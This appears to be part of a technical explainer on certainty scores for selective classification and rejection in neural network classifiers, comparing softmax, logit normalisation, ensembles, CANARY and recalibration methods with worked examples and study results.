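The last layer of a neural network is usually a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer computes one weighted sum of the features for each of the $K$ classes. These sums, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, are the logits. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

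$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The highest of these probabilities is the standard certainty score for a neural network, and "the softmax score" below always means this number.

With two classes, the softmax score is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Like the sigmoid of the distance to the decision boundary, it can therefore be close to 1 for an input far from all the training data.

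If the softmax probabilities were the true class probabilities, ranking by the softmax score would be Chow's rule and no other score could do better. Training pushes the network towards the true probabilities, because they minimise the average of the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. But developers often choose the training recipe with the highest accuracy, and a recipe can raise accuracy while making the probabilities worse.

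### Other functions of the logits

Several other scores use the same outputs. The margin and the entropy use the softmax probabilities. The highest logit, the gap between the two highest logits and the energy score, which is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, skip the softmax. With two classes, the softmax score, the margin, the entropy and the logit gap all rank predictions identically, because each depends only on the difference between the two logits. With many classes they can disagree. Writing $z_{(1)}$ for the highest logit, $z_{(2)}$ for the second highest and so on, the softmax score is

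$$\max_k p_k(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)})}}$$

Each class adds a term to the sum, and hundreds of tiny terms can add up to more than the runner-up's term. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes classifies two images. The two highest logits are 6 and 2 for image A, and 10 and 9 for image B. The other 998 logits are 0 for both images.

| Certainty score | Image A | Image B |
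|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Highest logit | 6 | 10 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 4 | 1 |
| Softmax score after doubling all logits | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Normalised highest logit, $p = 5$ | 0.999 | 0.911 |

The softmax score for image A is low because 998 very unlikely classes share 71% of the probability, although the runner-up has only 0.5%. Image B has a much higher softmax score, even though its runner-up has 26%. Doubling the logits (temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.5) shrinks the small terms much faster than the large ones and ranks A above B. At very low temperatures, the softmax score ranks predictions almost exactly as the logit gap does.

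Which order is better depends on the network. The softmax score benefits from the small logits if they contain evidence about how hard an image is, but scores that concentrate on the largest logits should do better if the small ones are mostly noise.

The last row of the table uses logit normalisation. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, propose subtracting the mean logit $\mu$, dividing by the size of the resulting list, and using the largest value as the score:

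$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} |z_j - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The power $p$ controls how much the largest logits dominate the denominator. At $p = 5$, a logit a tenth the size of the largest contributes a hundred-thousandth as much to the sum. The method fits only $p$, by trying whole numbers from 0 to 10 on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest AURC.

Subtracting the mean makes it possible to calculate the score from a full list of class probabilities, without access to the network. The logarithms of the softmax probabilities equal the logits minus a constant, and the subtraction removes that constant.

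However, the method can't work with two classes. After subtraction the two logits are $a$ and $-a$, so the score is $2^{-1/p}$ for every input.

### The study of 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested more than 20 such scores on 84 pretrained classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images for tuning and the other 45,000 for testing, and repeated this for ten random splits.

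Because E-AURC depends on accuracy, they divided it by the E-AURC of a random ranking. On this scale, 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is no better than chance. The ten predictions in the first section would score 0.147/0.235, or about 0.63.

The most striking case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, which classifies 85.6% of the images correctly. With the softmax score, the error rate among its accepted predictions never fell below about 5%, and at low coverage it rose as the threshold became stricter. The network therefore could not meet a 2% error limit at any coverage, while a vision transformer with only 73.7% accuracy could meet it at 36.2% coverage. After logit normalisation, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached 2% error at 55.3% coverage, its normalised E-AURC fell from 0.44 to 0.17, and its AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.874. Normalisation left its predictions unchanged and altered only the order in which they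 were accepted.

Considerable gains of this kind were possible for 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, nothing clearly beat the softmax score. VGG16, an older network with 71.6% accuracy, already had an AUROC of 0.866, and logit normalisation made its ranking slightly worse.

The average gains in normalised E-AURC differed sharply between scores:

| Certainty score | Needs tuning | Average gain over softmax |
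|---|---|---|
| Normalised highest logit | Yes | 0.069 |
| Softmax with temperature tuned for AURC | Yes | 0.058 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | No | 0.055 |
| Margin | No | 0.020 |
| Highest logit, entropy | No | 0 |

These averages count any gain below 0.01, and any loss, as zero. They therefore apply to a user who checks each score on labelled data and goes back to softmax if it doesn't help. A user who switched every network to the logit gap without checking would do worse than the averages in the table.

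For this check, fewer than 500 labelled images, or one for every two classes, were enough to bring logit normalisation close to its best performance. Tuning $p$ separately for each network made little difference, since using $p = 5$ for all of them gave an average gain of 0.068.

Before tuning, some of the more accurate networks had certainty scores that were worse at separating errors from correct predictions. After tuning, the order of the networks by AURC almost exactly matched their order by accuracy. A designer can therefore choose the most accurate network and then tune its certainty score, rather than give up accuracy for better rejection.

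The networks that gained most tended to have softmax scores that were too low, as for image A, although Cattelan and Silva had expected overconfidence to be the cause of the poor rankings. Networks that often gave scores above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well already. The suspected causes are training techniques that soften the labels. Label smoothing, for example, moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others, and mixup blends pairs of images along with their labels. Cattelan and Silva didn't train networks with and without these techniques, so this remains a hypothesis.

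The gains also held under distribution shift. Cattelan and Silva tuned a ResNet-50 on ordinary images and tested it on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the benchmark, where its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. Rejecting enough predictions to restore the original accuracy reduced coverage to 76.2% with the softmax score and 78.7% with the normalised logit. The difference was larger on artificially corrupted images, with coverages of 52.3% and 58.6% at the second of five levels of corruption.

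### Ensembles of networks

A single network's logits can't show whether another network trained on the same data would have disagreed. A deep ensemble provides this information. It consists of $M$ networks trained from different random starting points, and its class probabilities are the averages of theirs:

$$\bar{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

Suppose five networks classify the same input in a two-class problem. Three predict one class and two predict the other, each with a softmax score of 0.95 for its predicted class. The average score for the first class is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 0.59, so the ensemble rejects an input that each network alone would have accepted. If all five make the same mistake, the average stays at 0.95 and the ensemble accepts the wrong prediction.

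Ensembling can change the order of predictions in ways that no function of a single network's output can. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, five-network ensembles reduced E-AURC more than any other method tested, including recalibration.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training as a single network and five times as much computation for each prediction. Two alternatives need only one training run, but still need several passes for each prediction. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. The other method averages the predictions of copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

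It is also unclear how much of the benefit of ensembles comes from measuring disagreement. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their comparison partly because of the computation they require, and partly because several studies suggest that ensembles are simply more accurate classifiers, with no special ability to measure uncertainty. If so, training one larger network might be a better use of the same computation.

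### Networks trained to reject

Some networks learn during training which inputs to reject. SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed in 2019, has a second output $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 that decides whether to accept the input. If $\ell_i$ is the classification loss on example $i$ and $c$ is the desired coverage, training minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; c - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(x_i)\right)^{2}$$

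The first term is the average loss on accepted examples. The network could make this loss very small by accepting only a few easy examples, so the second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises coverage below the target. A third output classifies every example during training, because the shared layers would otherwise learn little from the rejected ones.

Deep Gamblers, from Liu, Wang and colleagues in 2019, treats classification as a bet. The network divides its probability between the $K$ classes and a reserve, $p_{\text{reject}}$, which is the amount it doesn't bet. The loss is

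$$-\log\!\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{reject}}}{o}\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $o$ is the payoff for a winning bet. A low payoff makes betting less attractive and the reserve larger. With a payoff of 2 and an input whose most likely class has an 80% chance of being right, the best strategy is to bet 0.6 on that class and keep 0.4 in reserve. If that chance is 50% or less, the best strategy is to keep everything in reserve. Even an ideal network would therefore give all such inputs the same reject output, and couldn't rank them against each other.

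Self-adaptive training, from Huang, Zhang and Zhang in 2020, also adds a reject output, but decides which examples should use it from the network's own record. It keeps a running average $t$ of the probability the network has given to an example's label, and uses the loss

$$-t \log p_y - (1 - t)\log p_{\text{reject}}$$

When the network repeatedly fails to learn a label, perhaps because the label is wrong, $t$ falls and training pushes the network towards rejecting that example. Self-adaptive training improved the ranking slightly in Rabanser and Papernot's tests.

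Some networks learn a reject output that can serve as the certainty score. According to Cattelan and Silva, Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that some of the leading methods of this kind ranked predictions better when the reject output was discarded after training and the plain softmax score was used instead. This suggests that such training helps mainly by producing a better classifier. A fair test of the reject output therefore has to compare it with the softmax score of the same network, because a comparison with an ordinary network's softmax score mixes the effect of the new training with that of the new score.

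Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, follow the same pattern in training networks that combine two kinds of input, such as video frames and the motion between them. They noticed that the combined softmax score was lower than the score from one input alone more often when the prediction was wrong. Their training penalises such drops. It also creates artificial failures by swapping some features between the two inputs, and teaches the network to assign these partly to an extra "outlier" class. At test time they ignore the extra class and use the ordinary softmax score. Their method lowered AURC by up to 9.58% compared with the best earlier one, partly because it also improved accuracy.

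### Distance to training images of the same class

All the scores so far come from the network's outputs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, propose CANARY, which also uses the features just before the last layer and leaves the network unchanged.

They argue that an image's features can move away from those of all the training images while its softmax score stays high. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, describes each image with 768 features. Because the softmax score is a single number, it rises fastest in one direction at any point in this 768-dimensional space. A small step in any of the 767 directions perpendicular to that one leaves the score almost unchanged.

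The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the same is true of any smooth single-number score, including CANARY's own. The direction also changes from point to point, so larger movements can affect the score. As Shin and Kim acknowledge, the argument implies only that a useful second score must vary in directions where the softmax score is flat. They had to determine by experiment which of those directions help identify errors.

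CANARY computes its score in four steps.

1. It takes the features of all training images that the network classified correctly, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most (their principal components), and removes these directions. What remains of an image's features is called the residual.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
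3. It converts this distance to a number $s_r$ between 0 and 1, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. It converts the softmax score in a similar way to $s_m$, so that high values of both indicate a typical correct prediction.
4. It combines them with a weight $w$, chosen on ordinary validation images:

$$S(x) = w \ln s_m(x) + (1 - w) \ln s_r(x)$$

Suppose one image has a high softmax score but an unusual residual, with $s_m = 0.9$ and $s_r = 0.02$, while another is average in both respects, with $s_m = s_r = 0.5$. With $w = 0.8$, the combined scores are −0.87 and −0.69, so the system would reject the first image before the second. With $w = 0.95$, they are −0.30 and −0.69, and the order reverses.

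Distance alone is a poor substitute for softmax. On ViT-B/16, a score based on the distance to the nearest training images of any class had an average AUROC of 0.49 under shift, no better than guessing, compared with 0.854 for the softmax score. Measuring distances within the predicted class improved the residual score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when it was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when Shin and Kim combined it with softmax. They conclude that the softmax score already contains most of what distances reveal about class membership. Measuring within the class still mattered for ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. There, a distance to training images of all classes made the combined score for ViT-B/16 worse.

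Shin and Kim's own tests don't support their claim that the first step, removing the main directions of variation, is essential for finding new information. The AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021 as the share of directions they removed ranged from 0% to 90%. The step does save memory, because the system stores 256 numbers per training image for ViT-B/16 instead of 768.

### CANARY's results on shifted data

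Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 shifted conditions each, making 385 cases in total. Seventy-five of the 77 conditions were artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the usual classes. CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score's E-AURC in 382 of the 385 cases. It did so on AUROC in 379, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

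The closest competing method also combines softmax with a residual, but it measures only the residual's overall size and doesn't compare the residual with the predicted class. It matched or improved on softmax in 289 conditions, and in the worst case its AUROC was 0.039 lower.

The average gains were modest and very uneven:

| Network | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Weight $w$ on softmax | Shifted AUROC, softmax | Shifted AUROC, CANARY | Fall in E-AURC |
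|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.840 | 1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 7% |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.830 | 0.838 | 10% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 11% |

The count of 382 therefore mainly shows that CANARY is safe to add. For the first two networks, the improvement is too small to matter in most applications. The conditions also aren't independent trials, because most reuse the same photographs with different corruptions. The largest gain was for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

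The gains shrink steadily as the softmax ranking on ordinary images improves, so a user can estimate the likely benefit before collecting any shifted data. To check that this wasn't due to differences in architecture, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with a softmax AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.08 percentage points under shift, and the version with 0.865 gained 0.42. Architecture can't explain the difference between these two, but the final stage of training also changes the features from which CANARY measures distances, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the quality of the softmax ranking.

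CANARY fell slightly below softmax in 11 of 77 conditions on ViT-L/16, a larger transformer whose softmax score ranks predictions very well. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a score based on distance to the decision boundary had a slightly higher average AUROC than CANARY for both networks tested. CANARY also can't detect a misclassified image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class, because the image's features are close to those of that class's training images.

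The method adds little memory use or prediction time. For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take about 0.6 GB and each prediction takes about 50 microseconds longer. But it needs labelled training images as well as the network's features.

### Can a logit score beat plain softmax?

Shin and Kim write that no score based on the logits consistently beats softmax, citing a large 2023 evaluation by Jaeger and colleagues. Cattelan and Silva found considerable gains from such scores for 58 of 84 networks. These findings are partly compatible, since the other 26 networks didn't gain. But that doesn't explain why logit scores did so badly in one study and so well in the other.

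The main reason is that the two studies tested different scores. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 alternatives, including the highest logit and the energy score, but not logit normalisation, the logit gap or a tuned temperature, which worked well for Cattelan and Silva. The studies agree on the scores they both tested. The highest logit without normalisation was worse than softmax on average for all five of Shin and Kim's networks, and it gave no meaningful gain for any of Cattelan and Silva's 84. Liu and colleagues found the same with video. Softmax had a lower AURC than the highest logit and the energy score on three of four datasets and was slightly worse on the fourth.

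Tuning explains only part of this difference, because the logit gap needs no tuning and still achieved about 80% of the average gain from logit normalisation. The successful scores all give little weight to the many small logits.

The choice of networks also matters, because networks with the same name can differ greatly. Cattelan and Silva's ConvNeXt-B had a softmax AUROC of 0.824, which logit normalisation raised to 0.877. Shin and Kim's ConvNeXt-B, which was first trained on a larger collection of images, already had a softmax AUROC of 0.871. For EfficientNet-B4, Cattelan and Silva's softmax AUROC was 0.822, rising to 0.877 with normalisation, and Shin and Kim's was 0.848. The architectures are the same within each pair, so training must account for most of the difference. Shin and Kim's networks had less to gain from normalisation, although their EfficientNet-B4 probably still had some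 room for improvement.

Distribution shift is an unlikely explanation, since logit normalisation kept its advantage on shifted images. Shin and Kim argue on geometric grounds that every logit score inherits the weakness of softmax, but their argument is inconclusive. ViT-B/16 has 1,000 logits and only 768 features, so its logits can preserve all the information in the features. A different function of those logits can vary in directions where the softmax score is flat. The argument is stronger for ResNet-50, because 1,000 logits can't preserve all the information in its 2,048 features.

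Neither study tested whether CANARY still helps once the logits are normalised. CANARY's gains were largest for the networks whose softmax scores ranked predictions worst, and logit normalisation also helps those networks most. So the class probabilities alone may provide some of the improvement, without storing any training features. Replacing the softmax score in CANARY's formula with a normalised logit, on the same five networks, would show how much of the improvement they provide.

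## Recalibrating a classifier's scores

Recalibration aims to turn a classifier's scores into accurate probabilities, whereas logit normalisation and CANARY aim to move errors down the ranking. The designer runs the trained classifier on a calibration set, compares its scores with the right answers, and fits a function $g$ that converts each score into a probability. In use, the system reports $g(s(x))$ in place of $s(x)$. Because $g$ uses only the classifier's scores, it can wrap almost any classifier.

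The ten predictions in the first section, with errors at scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, can serve as a very small calibration set.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, proposed training a support vector machine first and then fitting a sigmoid to its outputs. For a raw output $t$, the probability of class 1 is

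$$g(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha t + \beta)}}$$

The slope $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability rises, and the offset $\beta$ moves the curve sideways. Fitting sets both to the values that minimise the log loss, the usual training loss of neural networks.

If the classifier outputs a probability $p$, it is better to convert it to log-odds, $t = \log(p/(1-p))$, before fitting the sigmoid. Then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leave $p$ unchanged, so the fit can preserve probabilities that are already well calibrated. No slope and offset can do this if the sigmoid takes $p$ itself as input. Beta calibration is slightly more flexible because it replaces $\alpha t$ with $a \log p - b \log(1-p)$, which lets the curve bend differently at its two ends.

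Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the simplest of the methods they compared and often the most effective. Like logit normalisation, it works with the class probabilities alone.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the log loss on the calibration set is convex in $1/T$, so a simple search finds the minimum. There is exactly one minimum if the classifier gets at least one calibration example wrong. If it gets every example right, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, so fitting the temperature pushes all scores towards 1. This is most likely with a small calibration set, where it makes overconfidence worse. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

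Clarté and colleagues instead choose the temperature at which the average score equals the accuracy. If the ten predictions come from a two-class problem, this temperature is about 1.93 and lowers the average score from 0.796 to 0.70.

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label, because dividing the logits by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear transformation of the logits with this property. Matrix scaling, the general linear version, multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds an offset for each class. With 1,000 classes it has just over a million parameters, so it overfits easily. It can also lower accuracy by changing labels.

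### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

These two methods count right answers instead of assuming a particular curve. Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into bins by score, then gives each new prediction the share of right answers in its bin as its new score.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest squared difference from the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It starts with the outcomes sorted by score. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method pools the two and gives both their average, repeating this until no value is out of order. The last three columns below show the results for the ten predictions. Histogram binning uses five bins of two predictions each.

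| Score | Prediction | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.97 | right | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | wrong | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | right | 0.71 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | right | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
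| 0.55 | right | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Isotonic regression gives the top two predictions a probability of 1 based on only two examples. With so little data, Platt scaling is usually safer because it fits only two parameters.

### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction shows this uncertainty by giving two probabilities instead of one. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) describes an efficient version for two possible outcomes, which can be that the classifier's prediction is right or that it is wrong. This version fits isotonic regression twice for each new prediction. The first fit adds the new prediction to the calibration set as if it were wrong, and the fitted value for that prediction is $p_0$. The second adds it as if it were right, which gives $p_1$.

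Suppose a new prediction has a score of 0.96. If we count it as wrong, it joins the four predictions from 0.80 to 0.95 in a block where three of the five are right, so $p_0 = 0.6$. If we count it as right, it joins the predictions at the top, so $p_1 = 1$. The gap between the two values is wide because the calibration set is small.

One of the two numbers is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated, even with a small calibration set. When isotonic regression is fitted to the calibration examples together with the new one and its true outcome, it gives every example in a block that block's share of right answers. Exactly 75% of the examples with a value of 0.75 are therefore right. If the examples are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of these, so it has a 75% chance of being right. Vovk and colleagues state the result for independent draws, but the proof needs only exchangeability,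 the condition in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

The calibrated number is $p_1$ if the prediction is right and $p_0$ if it is wrong, so nobody knows which one to use at the time of the decision. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), which introduced the method, describes this as the price of perfect calibration. To get a single probability, Vovk and colleagues merge the two:

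$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

This choice minimises the worst-case increase in log loss compared with knowing which number to use, and it gives 0.71 in the example. The merged probability no longer has the guarantee, but this matters less with a large calibration set. One extra example then hardly changes the isotonic fit, so the two numbers converge, as *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the gap between them widens when isotonic regression overfits, so a wide gap can also serve as a warning.

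### Why the order of rejection stays the same

Suppose $g$ is strictly increasing, so a higher score always becomes a higher probability. Let the system accept some number of inputs, and let $\tau$ be the lowest score among them. Then

$$s(x) \geq \tau \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(s(x)) \geq g(\tau)$$

A threshold of $g(\tau)$ on the new scores therefore accepts the same inputs as a threshold of $\tau$ on the old ones. Conversely, any threshold on the new scores has a matching old threshold, which is the old score of the lowest-scoring input it accepts. At any fixed coverage, the system accepts the same predictions and makes the same errors before and after recalibration.

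Recalibration does change coverage at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts six of the ten predictions before temperature scaling and three afterwards. The accepted error rate rises from 1/6 to 1/3, although the accepted-error curve is identical. A comparison at one threshold can therefore make recalibration look harmful or helpful when it has only moved the system along the same curve.

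### When recalibration changes the order

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two predictions, but it creates ties. In the table, the only coverages available are 20%, 60% and 100% unless the system breaks ties arbitrarily. The ties aren't always harmful, because isotonic regression pools predictions where the calibration outcomes contradict the order of the scores. On the ten predictions, AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.74 if each tied pair counts as half, but the same outcomes determined the ties. On new data, pooling loses any real information in the original order.

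Centred isotonic regression avoids most ties by placing each block's value at its average score and drawing straight lines between these points. Venn–Abers prediction can create ties but cannot reverse the order of the scores, because $p_0$, $p_1$ and the merged probability never fall as the score rises.

Histogram binning can also reverse the order of predictions. In the table, the predictions that scored 0.80 and 0.85 end up above those that scored 0.90 and 0.95. Rabanser and Papernot mistakenly group histogram binning with the order-preserving methods in their argument about calibration, but they also advise against using it for rejection. They cite Le-Coz and colleagues, who found that histogram binning consistently lowered AUROC. So did vector scaling, which gives each class its own slope and offset.

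Temperature scaling preserves the order of inputs by softmax score when there are two classes but can change it when there are more, as images A and B showed in the previous section. In a three-class example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the first has the higher softmax score, 0.576 to 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the second has the higher score, 0.428 to 0.411.

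Two inputs swap places if the temperature at which their scores are equal lies anywhere between 1 and the fitted value. Such swaps therefore need not be very rare, although Rabanser and Papernot argue that they must be, because two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. Cattelan and Silva's gains from temperature scaling show that changes in the ranking can matter, but they chose the temperature to improve the ranking. There is no particular reason to expect the temperature that minimises log loss to improve it too.

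The last exception arises when a method recalibrates the probability of class 1, as Platt scaling usually does, because the proof assumes that $g$ acts on the certainty score. Suppose one input has log-odds of 1 and another has −1.2. The classifier predicts class 1 for the first with a certainty of 0.73, and class 0 for the second with 0.77. Adding an offset of 0.5 to both log-odds changes these certainties to 0.82 and 0.67, which reverses their order. This has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each class, and it can improve the ranking if the classifier systematically overrates one class.

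### What calibrated scores are good for

Recalibration matters when the rejection threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 cases a score of 0.9 but is right on only 70% of them, and a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error. Chow's rule accepts scores of at least 0.8, so the system accepts all 1,000 cases. A score of 0.9 implies 100 errors, but the system makes 300. Rejecting all the cases would have been equivalent to 200 errors.

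A designer can't detect this mistake from the ranking, because it doesn't show how often the classifier is right at any point in the order. A calibrated score would be 0.7, below the cut-off, and the system would reject the cases. If the cost of a rejection later rose to 0.35, the cut-off would fall to 0.65 and the system would accept them again, at a total cost of 300, instead of 350 for rejecting them. A designer could instead find each threshold by trying values on labelled data, but would have to repeat this for every new cost. Calibrated scores also work when the cost differs from case to case.

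*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that scores such as entropy are not optimal under Chow's rule, and evaluates ranking and calibration separately.

Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023), in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, separated scoring from calibration in a commercial system that reads invoices. They trained a model to predict whether the system had read all five important fields correctly, then applied beta calibration to its output. They used about 240,000 invoices, a tenth of them to fit the calibration. AUROC rose from 0.795 with the system's old certainty score to 0.911 with the new one, and the share of invoices processed automatically rose from 65.6% to 73.2% with no increase in errors. Beta calibration preserves the order of the scores, so these gains came from the new score, while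 calibration made its values usable as probabilities.

Kivimäki and colleagues say that rejection doesn't strictly need calibration, but that calibration makes a threshold easier to choose. Without it, they say, a new model or a significant shift in the data requires a new threshold. Recalibration lets the threshold stay at 0.8, but the function $g$ still has to be refitted on new labelled data each time.

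### Ranking error and the CIFAR-100 comparison

Rabanser and Papernot define a quantity that isolates bad ordering. Let $\eta_h(x)$ be the chance that the classifier's prediction for $x$ is right. At coverage $c$, let $A_c$ be the set of inputs the system accepts and $A_c^*$ the set of the same size with the highest chances of being right. The ranking error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X) \mid X \in A_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X) \mid X \in A_c]$$

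Suppose a classifier is right on 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of four equally common kinds of input. At 50% coverage, accepting the first two kinds gives the highest accuracy, 92.5%. A score that ranks the third kind above the second gives an accuracy of 87.5%, so its ranking error is 5 percentage points. Unlike E-AURC, the ranking error is zero when no score could do better. A strictly increasing recalibration leaves $A_c$ unchanged, so it can't reduce the ranking error.

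They add this to the other terms in their bound on the distance from the perfect curve. One of those terms, the approximation term for the classifier's own limitations, is a problem as printed. With two classes, it is the average of $|\eta_h(x) - \eta(x)|$ over accepted inputs, where $\eta(x)$ is the probability of class 1. If the classifier predicts class 0 for an input and is 99% likely to be right, the difference is 0.98, even though the prediction is very good.

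For predictions of class 1, the term is always zero, even when the predictions are bad. Suppose class 1 has a 10% chance on every input and the classifier always predicts it. The printed terms then add up to 0.1, but the actual distance from the perfect curve at 10% coverage is 0.9. The sum therefore doesn't reliably show where errors come from. The argument about ranking error doesn't depend on this sum.

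Their experiment on CIFAR-100 compared four certainty scores on three networks: a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. The scores were plain softmax, softmax after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble of five networks. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives these results:

| Certainty score | Small network, E-AURC | ECE | ResNet-18, E-AURC | ECE | WideResNet-50, E-AURC | ECE |
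|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling reduced calibration error by 94% but E-AURC by only about 1%. Self-adaptive training left the probabilities poorly calibrated but gave a lower E-AURC than temperature scaling. The ensemble's E-AURC was 24% below that of softmax on the small network.

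The comparison is easiest to interpret for temperature scaling, which changes only the confidence scores. Self-adaptive training and ensembles also change the predictions and therefore the accuracy, and E-AURC partly depends on accuracy.

### Which recalibration method works best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of recalibration methods so far. Each of its 1,791 experiments uses one model's predictions on one dataset. Most of the data are tables, and the rest are images. The models range from logistic regression and random forests to recent neural networks. The benchmark fits each method on validation predictions and evaluates it on test predictions.

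The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It penalises poor calibration and, unlike ECE, any loss of the ability to tell classes apart.

Berta and colleagues rank the methods by win rate, the average share of competitors that a method beats. With two classes, the best on average were Platt scaling on log-odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to Platt's formula. The benefit of recalibrating varied greatly. For classical models on tabular data, the best win rate was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the uncalibrated predictions. On images, Platt scaling had a win rate of over 0.8, compared with less than 0.2 for the uncalibrated predictions.

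Structured matrix scaling performed best with more than two classes, and its win rate on images was close to 0.95. It is a version of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the number of examples and classes. Ordinary matrix scaling hardly improved on temperature scaling, despite having many more parameters. Members of the same team invented both quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, but the code and data are public, so others can check the rankings.

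Methods that produce step functions did worse than those that produce smooth ones. Histogram binning often gave worse Brier scores than no recalibration, although it scored well on ECE, and centred isotonic regression beat the standard version. Merged Venn–Abers probabilities barely improved on the uncalibrated ones for two-class tabular data, but ranked fourth on two-class images. Vovk and colleagues had found Venn–Abers prediction consistently more accurate than Platt scaling and isotonic regression, but they used a cross-validated version and tested far fewer alternatives.

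CalArena's ranking of methods doesn't measure how well they work for rejection. Two strictly increasing functions of the same score can have very different Brier scores and still accept the same predictions at every coverage. Quadratic scaling, the winner with two classes, may even worsen the order of predictions, because its squared term can make the probability fall again at extreme scores. The Brier score also covers the probabilities of all classes, whereas rejection usually depends only on the highest. Berta and colleagues have published the predictions behind every experiment, so anyone could compute accepted-error curves for these methods without training any classifiers.

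## Conformal prediction as a wrapper for rejection

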